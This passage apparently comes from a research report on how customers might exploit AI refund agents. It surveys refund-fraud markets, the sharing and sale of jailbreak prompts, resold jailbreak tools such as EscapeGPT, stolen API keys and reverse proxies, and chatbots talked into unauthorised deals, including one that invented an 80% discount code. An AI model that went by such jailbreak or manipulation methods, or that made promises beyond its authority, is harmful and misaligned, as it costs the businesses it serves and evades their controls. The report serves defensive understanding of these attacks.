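Chase had not disclosed its total losses when it filed its first four lawsuits in October 2024. Michigan Public (2024) counts two individuals and two businesses as defendants in those suits, which sought about $660,000. By April 2025 the bank had won all four and recovered about $580,000, according to *JPMorgan is going after even more customers* (Rogelberg, 2025). That recovery rate is far higher than the Australian tax office's, but Chase chose whom to sue, and the largest of these defendants' debts was more than $290,000. The bank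 had also filed five smaller suits and sent over 1,000 letters asking customers to repay. The number of letters is the best public indication of how many people took part. Chase blocked the accounts involved and charged overdraft fees, according to the Express Tribune.

As in Australia, some participants were not amateurs who had copied a video. In one Georgia case, Chase alleged that a masked man deposited a $73,000 cheque into the defendant's account.

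### How publicity affects use and detection

Public posting brings in people who have no criminal contacts and would never look for a refund service. They no longer have to spend weeks learning the trade, which removes a safeguard for victims. But they tend to use their own names and accounts, so they are easy to find later. When a fault in August 2023 let Bank of Ireland customers withdraw or transfer more money than they had, the bank could identify them. It told them they were liable and that it would debit their accounts.

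Companies can also read public posts, and they can see a sudden rush of users in their records. This may explain why the Chase error ended quickly, whereas the cashback flaw, which needed no publicity to work, was still open to question months after its discovery. But there is no direct evidence that TikTok videos alerted Chase. In Australia, warnings came from tip-offs and banks before the tax office identified the social media posts in April 2022. The office does not know when the posts began to circulate, so they may have followed the growth of the fraud as well as contributed to it.

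Detecting a problem also does not mean it can be fixed quickly. Pinduoduo could withdraw a coupon, but the Australian tax office had to keep paying refunds to real businesses while it looked for fake ones. ANAO found that the tax office had no procedure for a fraud on this scale, and that nobody had combined the warning signs from its different departments.

If someone found wording that made an AI support agent grant refunds, other customers could copy it as easily as a coupon code. People have already shared ways to use company chatbots for free. The company issuing the refunds could search its chat logs for the copied wording, unless customers had rephrased it. If customers instead copied a false story, such as one about a cracked lamp, the company would have to separate them from honest claimants, a problem tax offices also face.

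## How jailbreak prompts are shared and sold

Since late 2022, people have copied prompts that jailbreak chatbots, and customers could copy wording that works on a refund agent in the same way. Jailbreaks spread easily because they are only text, which anyone can paste into a chat window and test immediately. The evidence on this trade comes from chatbots that produce text, and none of the researchers tested a deployed agent that could pay anyone.

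### From first post to reuse

In January 2023, somebody posted a jailbreak on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Variants began to appear a month later on other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat platform whose servers people join by invitation, and new ones kept appearing until October. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs this history from 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023.

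Shen and colleagues gathered prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts. They counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way. They used a program to sort the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording, which they call "communities". Nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared them over 42 days. The 11 larger groups involved 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapt a jailbreak once they see that it works.

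Jailbreaks reached the websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a developer who watched only the websites would have found them late. This lag applies to the early trade, though, because from September 2023 more than three-quarters of jailbreaks came from the websites themselves.

One family of prompts spread much more slowly. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. This may be because members had asked each other in Discord comments not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The researchers found the six Discord servers they studied through a public directory, so the study would have missed more secretive groups.

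Developers responded with a patch, and when the researchers tested a version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular wordings more than the ideas behind them.

How long a jailbreak keeps working is harder to determine. Shen and colleagues found five that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. But they tested fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so the 240 days measure only how long the text stayed online, which could be much longer than the jailbreak kept working.

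### A public vote on what works

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024, let people find working jailbreaks without reading through forums. Users uploaded prompts, and the site listed them after a brief check. Anyone logged in could vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it failed, and the prompts with the most net votes appeared at the top.

These votes were probably a better test of quality than the vouches that refund services rely on, because a voter could try a jailbreak for free in a minute, whereas a client of a refund service has to risk an order. The ranking could still go out of date, because a popular prompt would stay near the top after a patch unless its supporters changed their votes. The ranking was also as useful to defenders as to jailbreakers.

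In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used the site for defence. They recovered 188 archived copies of it and estimated which jailbreaks people would have used on each day of 2023. They assumed that half of the choices came from novices, who picked the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half from experienced users, who picked those gaining votes fastest. They added jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection and a large set of harmless messages, then trained a detector, a separate program that checks each message before it reaches the model and flags suspected jailbreaks.

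A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own past judgements, with no new labels from people. When set to wrongly flag one harmless message in 1,000, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while one that was never retrained missed about 4%. Retraining worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones.

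This may make jailbreaks look slower to change than they are. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so some of the later change may only reflect users voting on an old list. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. That may be true of people who posted prompts for fun, but someone earning money from a jailbreak would try to evade it.

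Jailbreaks may also have become harder to reuse on different models. In 2023, the best ones written for ChatGPT worked more than 90% of the time on models from Google and other developers. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 exploits that online communities shared between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The researchers altered each exploit in 71 ways, such as by translating or encoding it, and only 17% of those alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time across several model families.

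Many of the alterations may have made a prompt worse, so the 2.0% does not measure how often the prompts succeed as people posted them. A separate analysis of 22,152 tests in the same paper found success rates of 11% for exploits that the researchers rated as low risk and 17% for those they rated as moderate risk. The paper provides better evidence that a jailbreak for one model often fails on another than it does about how often shared jailbreaks work.

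### Jailbreaks as a paid product

By mid-2023, some people were selling AI tools for cybercrime while others gave similar ones away. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services that sold AI for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 projects with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where people can build and share chatbots.

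The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and worked out what most of them ran on.

| Service | Advertised price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, apparently with a jailbreak prompt |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 |
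| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model with few safeguards |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model with few safeguards |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | An older OpenAI model with few safeguards |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | A free model with no safeguards |

At least six of the nine therefore resold an OpenAI model, and four relied on jailbreak prompts. All but two of the 198 free projects ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the researchers found that 197 used jailbreak prompts.

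EscapeGPT's seller added only a web page and a jailbreak prompt to a mainstream model, and charged subscribers about $65 a month. The prompt told the model to play a rule-breaking confidant. Lin and colleagues found a similar prompt on JailbreakChat, where subscribers could have copied it for free.

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT did badly on every task the researchers set, while Evil-GPT did much better at a twelfth of the price. The researchers also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum members complained of the same thing.

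The study's best-known figure is the $28,325 that WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The payments are public records, so they are better evidence than a seller's claims. However, they show only that people would pay for an AI without restrictions, not that WormGPT supplied one.

These businesses also depended on AI companies that did not want them as customers. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired its older models in January 2024.

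### What is for sale now

Sellers still market mainstream models under new names. Google's team for tracking hackers, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, judged that the underground market for AI tools had matured in 2025 and was offering products that combined several functions. In February 2026 the group described Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a custom AI that ran privately on the seller's servers. But the toolkit ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts it had identified.

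Free alternatives have improved as well. An *uncensored model* is one that anyone can download and has no working safeguards, so it needs no jailbreak. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used software to identify 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. Someone who only wants phishing emails has little reason to pay for a jailbreak if a free model will write them.

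*AI in the underground*, by Sophos, a security company that monitors criminal forums, describes a similar split in 2026. Forum members swapped jailbreaking advice in open threads, including prompt templates and lessons from failed attempts. Sellers charged for access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, though Sophos did not verify their claims. Some established members also advertised for prompt engineers, which suggests that they valued people who could keep producing new prompts. Other members dismissed AI and urged people to rely on their own skills.

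### Stolen accounts and keys

Access to a model usually comes as an account or an *API key*, a code that lets software use the model at the key owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how thieves steal these keys and cloud accounts from companies and how they are traded on underground markets. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that Google found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and some whose bills reached $1 million before they cut off the thieves. A service called Jet Night sells unlimited model use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

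Other sellers charge much less. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with Google's chief threat analyst, reports discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account.

Sellers can get some of the AI access they resell through free trials instead of stealing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that opens accounts automatically, uses up their free trials and then opens more. This is promotion abuse, much like the bonus hunters' bulk purchases of shopping accounts, but the reward is computing time. Other tools pool many accounts behind one connection, so that several users can share the cost and the AI company cannot easily tell them apart.

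Many buyers want access to a model, not forbidden content. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces part of the demand to researchers and students who cannot afford the official price or who live where the companies do not offer their models. Some sellers cheat them by supplying a different model from the one advertised. Pogorelec (2026) describes a criminal use in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reporting that stolen keys power an automated hacking tool sold on forums.

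Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 gives the most detailed account of one such business. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft filed the first complaint in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024, against ten unidentified people. The court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

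Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. Microsoft alleges that members collected publicly exposed customer credentials, used them to access AI service accounts, altered what the services would produce and resold the access. Buyers also received instructions for making forbidden content, mostly sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities.

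One tool named in Microsoft's amended complaint was a *reverse proxy*, a server that sits between users and the AI service. In general, such a server can add a stolen key to each request, so customers can use the key without seeing it. They therefore cannot pass it to friends, and the operator can cut off anyone who stops paying.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Members then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft suspects that others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One sender claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but that sender had an obvious motive to make a rival look important. These allegations come from Microsoft, which is the plaintiff in a civil case and has an interest in presenting the seizure as a success. Still, the emails suggest that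 members had little loyalty to each other once they faced legal trouble.

### Why access may sell better than a prompt

A buyer gets a copy of the prompt and can post it anywhere. Hiding the prompt behind a web page protects it only weakly. Of the projects that Lin and colleagues studied in 2023, 55 hid their prompts, and the researchers got 54 of them to reveal the text by asking in the right way. A key behind a proxy is much easier to keep secret, and customers have to return to the seller for continued access.

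Access to an AI service also holds its value better than a jailbreak when the developer responds. If the developer patches a jailbreak, it stops working for every earlier customer and the seller has to find a new one, whereas a banned account can be replaced from stock, which is how some sellers can promise replacements. Buyers of access can also see how much they are saving because AI companies publish their prices, while a jailbreak has no official price and usually has free alternatives.

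Nobody has compared sales of prompts with sales of access, so this explains only what sellers advertise. The two products also overlap. Storm-2139 allegedly sold stolen access together with a way around the safeguards, and a jailbreak is worth more to someone who can use it on an expensive model that another company is paying for.

### Motives, and agents that hold money

Most people who share jailbreaks seem to do so out of curiosity rather than as a business. Of the 803 accounts that posted one in Shen and colleagues' data, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for over 100 days, and one posted 36 across three Discord servers. Status among other members may explain some of this effort, although the researchers did not ask anyone why they took part. Skilled jailbreakers can also earn money legally through prize contests and bug bounties.

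Many others want content that the models refuse to write. When Piet and colleagues cleaned up the jailbreaks in the earlier collection, they removed 1,036 of 2,674 because these were long role-play stories, mostly meant to produce sexual material. Muah.AI, which offers this kind of role-play using uncensored models, reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month.

These motives make jailbreaks unusually public. Exploits that pay cash would probably be less public, because people with money at stake have more reason to keep quiet. Some Discord members kept their prompts private even though they had only text to lose. The number of refund exploits on public forums could therefore be a poor guide to how many exist.

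A public vote would also work less well for exploits than for jailbreaks. People can try a jailbreak for free and ignore a failure. To try an exploit on the lamp shop's agent, a customer needs an account and an order, and each failure leaves a record that the shop can use against them. Fewer people would test each method, and they would learn the result more slowly.

Researchers count a jailbreak as successful when the model writes the forbidden answer, but that may not be enough to get money from a shop. If the lamp shop's payment code blocks refunds over £30, the customer gets nothing even when the agent writes that it has approved £500. A prompt that works on one shop's agent may fail on another's because their instructions, tools and limits differ. It could still work at many shops if they rent the same model or buy the same support software, but no study has tested how often that happens.

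Detectors built for jailbreaks would help against only some attacks. They work because general-purpose jailbreaks tend to resemble each other and differ from ordinary messages. Direct prompt injections may share these traits, but false claims that a lamp is cracked do not.

The trade in stolen customer accounts is a partial equivalent of the trade in stolen access. Nobody needs to buy access to the lamp shop's agent, which talks to any customer for free. But a fraudster may lack an account with a long, clean order history that the agent will treat as trustworthy. Refund services were already buying stolen customer accounts before AI agents started handling these conversations.

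## How sellers win trust and set prices

Suppose somebody finds wording that makes the lamp shop's agent refund £30 on almost any order, and offers to sell it for £50. A buyer should wonder why the seller doesn't just use it. The seller, in turn, risks the first buyer posting the wording on a forum that evening. Refund services have found a way around both problems, but sellers of written methods mostly have not. This evidence comes from markets in stolen cards, refund fraud and hacking tools, and none of it concerns deployed agents.

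### Why an exploit is hard to sell

An exploit, like a jailbreak prompt, is easy to copy and hard to show to a buyer before payment. The seller also keeps it after each sale and can sell it again.

Those extra sales matter because each new user makes the shop likely to patch the exploit sooner. If the shop notices after about 200 unusual refunds, four people sharing the exploit can expect 50 each, but 100 people can expect only two each. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the exploit works and how many others have it, and a seller has no way to prove that no other copies exist.

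Still, a person with a working exploit can make more money by selling it than by using it alone. Sun and colleagues found that refund sellers prefer shopping accounts with a long order history and few past claims. One person has few such accounts, and each claim makes an account look more suspicious. Each client brings another account and a real order. If a seller's own account can survive three false claims for $1,000 laptops, the seller makes $3,000 working alone. Fifty clients who each pay 20% of a $1,000 refund bring in $10,000. This would explain why sellers want clients, though Sun and colleagues did not interview any sellers.

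Other reasons for selling should worry a buyer more. The seller may be unable to turn the exploit's proceeds into cash, may expect a patch soon, or may have no exploit at all.

### The lemons argument

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio of Microsoft Research examined accounts of the trade in stolen card numbers on Internet Relay Chat, an early system of public chat channels. Security companies had described a busy and sophisticated market, but Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell a card number worth $2,000 for 50 cents. A large part of their answer was that many sellers were "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing.

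In one of their examples, a stolen card number costs an honest seller $1.00 to obtain and earns a buyer $1.50 on average, so both gain if they trade at $1.25. Then cheats start offering an equal number of worthless cards. Buyers cannot tell the two kinds apart, so they will pay at most 75 cents, the average value of a card. Honest sellers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market to the cheats, and the trades that would have benefited both sides do not happen.

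A market can survive cheats if the real goods are valuable enough to make up for what buyers lose to them, a loss Herley and Florêncio call a "ripper tax". In one example, a stolen card sells for $3.50 and earns the buyer $35 if it works. Buyers who insist on doubling their money need to earn an average of $7 per card, so at least one in five must work. At that rate, 1,000 sales give buyers a profit of $3,500, while cheats take $2,800 and honest sellers get $700.

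The 80% share of cheats in this example is an illustration, and it depends heavily on how much fraud banks are assumed to prevent. Herley and Florêncio start from an average loss of $350 per stolen card and assume that banks prevent 90% of it. If banks prevented 98%, a working card would earn only $7, and the same calculation would put the share of cheats at zero.

There was better evidence that cheating was common. Earlier researchers had found that 22% of the card numbers posted on one channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every real number passes. The channel's commands for testing cards did not work as advertised and may have existed to steal the cards. One seller posted a screenshot of a bank account holding $21,431.18, but anyone could have edited the figure. Exposed cheats could return under new nicknames.

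Herley and Florêncio concluded that the market had two tiers. Criminals with reliable partners traded among themselves and avoided the cheats. That left the open channels to newcomers, people looking for partners, people who could not cash out what they had stolen, and the cheats. By this reasoning, a seller who advertises an exploit to strangers probably cannot profit from it directly.

Herley and Florêncio also warn against measuring a market by its advertisements. The security company Symantec had added up the asking prices of the cards it saw and got $163 million. It then estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming a $350 loss on every card. But Herley and Florêncio found no confirmed sales in any of the studies they reviewed. Assuming that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, they arrived at $82 million, about a 65th of Symantec's $5.3 billion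 estimate. They added that inflated estimates help to recruit criminals, who arrive expecting easy money and instead lose money to cheats.

Counts of refund-fraud advertisements need the same caution. VPNCentral's *Refund fraud is becoming an underground service business* describes a sample of 3,686 posts gathered by Flare, which sells monitoring of criminal forums. Only about 1,639 of the posts were unique, because sellers post the same advertisement in many places.

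### How sellers show that they can deliver

The lemons argument fits refund services less well. Retailers have confirmed some of the refunds that clients boasted about, and prosecutors have documented thousands more, so at least some sellers deliver. Herley and Florêncio were also describing channels where sellers had almost no way to build a reputation, while later forums and Telegram groups give sellers more ways to do so.

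Vouches are the most familiar way for sellers to win trust. Button and colleagues found that group members challenge boasts they don't believe. One member said he had offered a rival $500 to post proof of a single successful claim. Members also warn each other about cheats. Some urged the group to report one seller to Telegram so that the app would label his account a scam.

Warnings are as easy to fake as vouches, and both can be advertising. One poster in the Portsmouth data complained that yet another seller had run off with clients' money, then told readers to switch to a particular service. Digitpatrox reports that Flare's analysts found an underground guide to telling honest card shops from fraudulent ones, and that parts of it seemed to promote specific services.

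A buyer who doesn't trust the seller can use a middleman, who holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Sun and colleagues found people advertising this service on the forums. In the Chinese-language trade, the service has grown into whole marketplaces on Telegram. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) reports that these "guarantee marketplaces" typically have hundreds to thousands of sellers each. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles one of these sellers. The group moved from one marketplace to another around May 2026 and, as IntelFusions notes, followed a rule against using two at once. It had bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames. Because sellers can change names so easily, a marketplace that holds the money probably gives a buyer more assurance than the seller's reputation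 does.

A middleman is much less useful for selling a method than for selling a refund. If a client pays for a refund on a laptop, a bank statement shows whether the money arrived. To check wording meant to fool the lamp shop's agent, the middleman has to read it, and then has a copy. The buyer can also use the wording successfully and claim it failed. Because an agent's answers vary, the middleman could not easily tell who was lying.

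In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of the ways sellers try to reassure buyers. They used a language model to label 1.1 million messages posted in 167 Telegram communities between January 2023 and March 2025, and found 11 kinds of trust signal, including vouches, middlemen, proof of delivery, free samples and warranties. An earlier study found 28 kinds on forums, which have features Telegram lacks, such as stable identities and formal reputation scores.

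Sellers used these signals mainly when they were asking for money. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, messages offering something for sale contained 0.70 signals on average, compared with 0.09 for messages offering something for free. This is consistent with sellers using the signals to overcome buyers' doubts.

To estimate how many trust signals a buyer sees, the researchers simulated 10,000 visitors who each looked at recent messages in a few communities. The visitors came across about five signals per community. The signals were unevenly spread. Among communities that sold tools for cyberattacks, one accounted for more than 99% of the vouching. Reports of scams were rare everywhere, which makes it harder for buyers to avoid cheats.

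Ricaldi and colleagues did not test whether any of the signals they list was truthful or persuaded anyone, and some are doubtful. For example, they list payment in cryptocurrency, partly because it suggests that a seller knows the trade. But a buyer cannot reverse a cryptocurrency payment, and Herley and Florêncio gave irreversible payments as one reason that cheated buyers had no remedy.

### Commission, tutorial or free post

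Sun and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen refund sellers and found that they charged about 15% to 30% of the refund, with a minimum fee of $30 to $50. Button and colleagues compared 14 sellers offering refunds from Amazon's British site and found rates of 13% to 30%.

VPNCentral reports higher figures from Flare, at 30% to 50%. Prices may have risen, or Flare may have sampled different sellers. The origin of the numbers is clearer in the two academic studies, so their range is safer to use. Flare is the main source for tutorial prices, which are commonly between $50 and $300.

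| | Commission | Tutorial | Free post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 15–30% of the refund, often with a minimum of $30–50 | $50–300 | Nothing |
| When the buyer pays | After the refund arrives | Before reading it | Never |
| Who loses the fee or price if the method fails | The seller | The buyer | Nobody |
| Who has the method afterwards | The seller | The seller and every buyer | Everyone |

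A commission solves most of the buyer's problem because the buyer no longer has to judge whether the method works. Suppose four out of five sellers are cheats, and a working tutorial would earn its buyer $400. A tutorial picked at random is worth $80 on average, so a buyer who pays $100 for one can expect to lose $20. With a 20% commission on a $1,000 laptop, the buyer pays $200 only after the $1,000 has arrived. A seller with no working method earns nothing, and the buyer can try another seller.

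The same arrangement would suit exploits that work on AI agents only some of the time. The seller would bear the risk of failed attempts, and the client would not need to know whether a failure came from bad luck or a patch.

The seller now has to worry that the client will keep the whole refund. One service's terms, which Button and colleagues reprint, raise the fee by 10% if the client hasn't paid within 24 hours. After 36 hours the service threatens to have the shop cancel the refund and file a police report, and to publish the client's personal information. It can make these threats because the client has already handed over a name, an address and a shopping account login, which work as security for the fee.

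They also give a dishonest seller something to steal. One member complained that a seller had stolen his identity, and another claimed that 90% of sellers disappear once a client has filled in the form. The 90% figure comes from an annoyed customer, but it shows why clients still look for vouches even when they pay nothing in advance.

Minimum fees limit what a refund service can profitably sell. A client who paid a $35 fee for a $30 refund would lose money, and the same fee would take more than a third of a $100 refund. These services would therefore get little business from an agent with a low refund limit unless they cut their minimum or combined many small claims. Some sellers do accept small jobs. The Portsmouth data include a vouch for a $65 refund and another from a client who had used a seller for at least six food-delivery orders.

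A $300 tutorial costs less than the 20% commission on two $1,000 refunds, so anyone planning several frauds should prefer the tutorial if it works. Clients who keep paying commission may doubt that it does. They may also want things a tutorial cannot supply, such as forged documents and an experienced caller.

Sellers earn money at once from a tutorial, but it creates competitors and shortens how long the exploit works. The best time to write one may be when the seller expects a patch soon, so buyers have reason to be suspicious. Experienced sellers can also earn more from teaching the business than from a single trick. Sun and colleagues found one seller who offered a core book with optional extra tutorials. Scammers know that novices will pay for lessons, and Button and colleagues quote a member who said he had seen people send $1,000 to scammers who promised to teach them.

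Much of the advice is free. In the Telegram communities devoted to cybercrime tutorials, Ricaldi and colleagues found that only 4% of the messages they checked offered anything for sale. Some people probably share methods for status or to help friends, but free advice can also bring sellers customers. Refund sellers run channels where do-it-yourself users help each other, and offer to fix failed refunds for a fee, so a novice who learns a free method there and gets stuck is a likely customer.

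### Why trusted sellers charge no more

Sun and colleagues found no sign that sellers with a good name charge more, even though buyers who fear being cheated should be willing to pay extra for such sellers. They compared the 100 sellers' fees with their forum reputation, the number of likes they had received and how long they had been advertising. None of these made a significant difference to the rates or the minimum fees.

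The commission may be part of the reason, since a client who pays only for success has less need to pay extra for reliability. Clients may also put little faith in forum ratings. Competition probably matters as well. One seller in the Portsmouth data promised to match prices, but only those of rivals "in our league".

A good reputation could still pay well by attracting more clients and larger orders. The top-rated seller whose price list Sun and colleagues studied accepted Walmart orders of up to $30,000, while another seller would handle only one item worth up to $600. At a 25% rate, the first could charge up to $7,500 per order and the second up to $150. More clients and larger orders seem the most likely explanation, but the study did not count how many orders each seller handled. It also compared advertised rates, and two sellers who both advertise 15% to 30% may charge different rates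 within that range.

Button and colleagues' comparison of sellers gives little support to their suggestion that the lowest rates come from less competent sellers trying to win business. The seller with the highest order limit, £15,000, charged 15%, and the cheapest, at 13%, promised instant refunds on orders of up to £6,000. The three who charged a flat 30% had limits of £5,000 or less. But these limits and speeds are the sellers' own claims, and sellers who are paid only on success can promise a great deal without having to return any fees if they fail.

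## Cases in which users exploited deployed AI agents

People have already exploited deployed agents, but they gained little in most of the documented cases. Their gains depended mainly on whether the agent could deliver the benefit itself. Agents that could do the work or send the money gave users the benefit before anyone at the company stepped in, whereas if an agent could only promise a discount, the company withdrew the promise before losing any money. These cases all involve AI systems, unlike the evidence from refund fraud and coupons, but several rest largely on social media posts.

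### Discounts that companies refused to honour

Two cases in which users exploited company chatbots brought publicity but no money. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a former employee of the social network X, got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe SUV for $1, and posted about it on X. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026). It could easily refuse because its staff still had to hand over the car. A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD, got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was.

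In a British case from February 2026, a small online business's chatbot offered 80% off to a customer who actually wanted the goods, and the owner asked for advice on a Reddit legal forum. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* reports the owner's posts in detail, but they are the only source, so the account gives only one side of the dispute.

The chatbot answered questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., when the owner was away. It could also record orders and contact details, but it had no authority to set prices. It had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour talking to it about maths and percentages, moved on to discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed by the answers. The chatbot offered him 25% off and later 80%, with a discount code it had made up.

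The shop's checkout rejected the code. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that the customer then paid a deposit on a large order and typed the code into the comments. The owner said the order was worth more than £8,000. If that was the price before the discount, the discount was worth at least £6,400, which is consistent with his statement that it would have cost him thousands. The customer threatened to sue when the owner tried to cancel, but the owner returned the deposit and cancelled the order anyway.

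The customer fully persuaded the chatbot, but the code it gave was worthless because the checkout accepted only codes the shop had issued. Nobody could have profited from copying the exploit either, since the next customer would also have received a worthless code.

Companies have also withdrawn offers from customers who do not seem to have tricked anyone. In June 2026 a car dealer's chatbot offered to buy back a customer's car, and the dealer revoked the offer as too generous, according to *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026). The title of Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) indicates that the customer thought he was bargaining with a human salesman. His position was much stronger than that of the man with the 80% code, because he had no obvious reason to doubt the offer.

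### Who bears the cost of a chatbot's promise

The best-known ruling on the subject concerns an honest customer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) explains that Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay when he applied.

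In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot told customers.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages for *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and he had lost money by relying on them. It did not enforce the chatbot's words as a contract. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts in other countries, but its reasoning is simple enough that other courts could easily adopt it.

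Hinojosa proposes a broader basis for holding companies to what their chatbots promise. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a business can be bound by a deal that its agent had no permission to make, if the business itself led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent had permission. (In law, an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else.) A shop that puts its brand on a chatbot and calls it customer service gives customers good reason to think that it speaks for the shop, and they cannot see which of its promises the shop has authorised.

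Hinojosa argues that the business should bear the loss because it chose to use the chatbot and is best placed to prevent mistakes. If a standard disclaimer were enough to escape liability, companies could save money on staff and leave customers to pay for the chatbot's errors. One objection is that liability would discourage companies from trying new technology. Hinojosa replies that it would push them to test their chatbots and keep people involved.

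The argument is convincing for someone like Moffatt but much weaker for the customer with the 80% code, because apparent authority protects only *reasonable* belief. He had spent an hour raising the discount, and the checkout had rejected the code as invalid. English law also generally lets a seller out of a contract when the buyer knew that the price was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per skin, and the court refused to let the buyer take advantage of the mistake.

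There may not have been a contract. Under English law, a customer's online order is usually an offer to buy, which the shop can reject, although this depends on the shop's terms and whether it has already confirmed the order. The owner's refund settled the matter in practice, and neither dev.ua nor Hinojosa reports a court case.

Smaller concessions are harder for a company to refuse to honor. Suppose a customer talks the lamp shop's agent into 15% off. Shops often give such discounts, so the customer could reasonably believe this one was genuine. The customer therefore has a better legal claim than someone who asks for 80% off, and is also less likely to attract attention.

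The law helps a company less once the money has been paid. The British owner only had to cancel an order, but a shop whose agent has already refunded £30 on a false claim has to get the money back, and suing would cost more than the £30.

### Support chatbots as free computing

Some users exploit a company's chatbot to get free access to the AI model behind it. On 6 March 2026, someone on X posted a tip about using Claude, Anthropic's model, for free through Amazon's customer support. Other people posted examples of Amazon's chatbot writing code and giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The magazine CIO reproduced the misuse itself and reported it in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). More than two weeks after the tip, CX Foundation found that Amazon had still not stopped the misuse.

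A similar story about the restaurant chain Chipotle is more disputed. In March 2026 Nishant Hooda posted on LinkedIn that Pepper, Chipotle's ordering and support chatbot, would answer coding questions. Hooda runs Docket, which CX Foundation lists as a seller of AI agent testing, so he had a commercial interest in publicising such failures. CX Foundation reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem.

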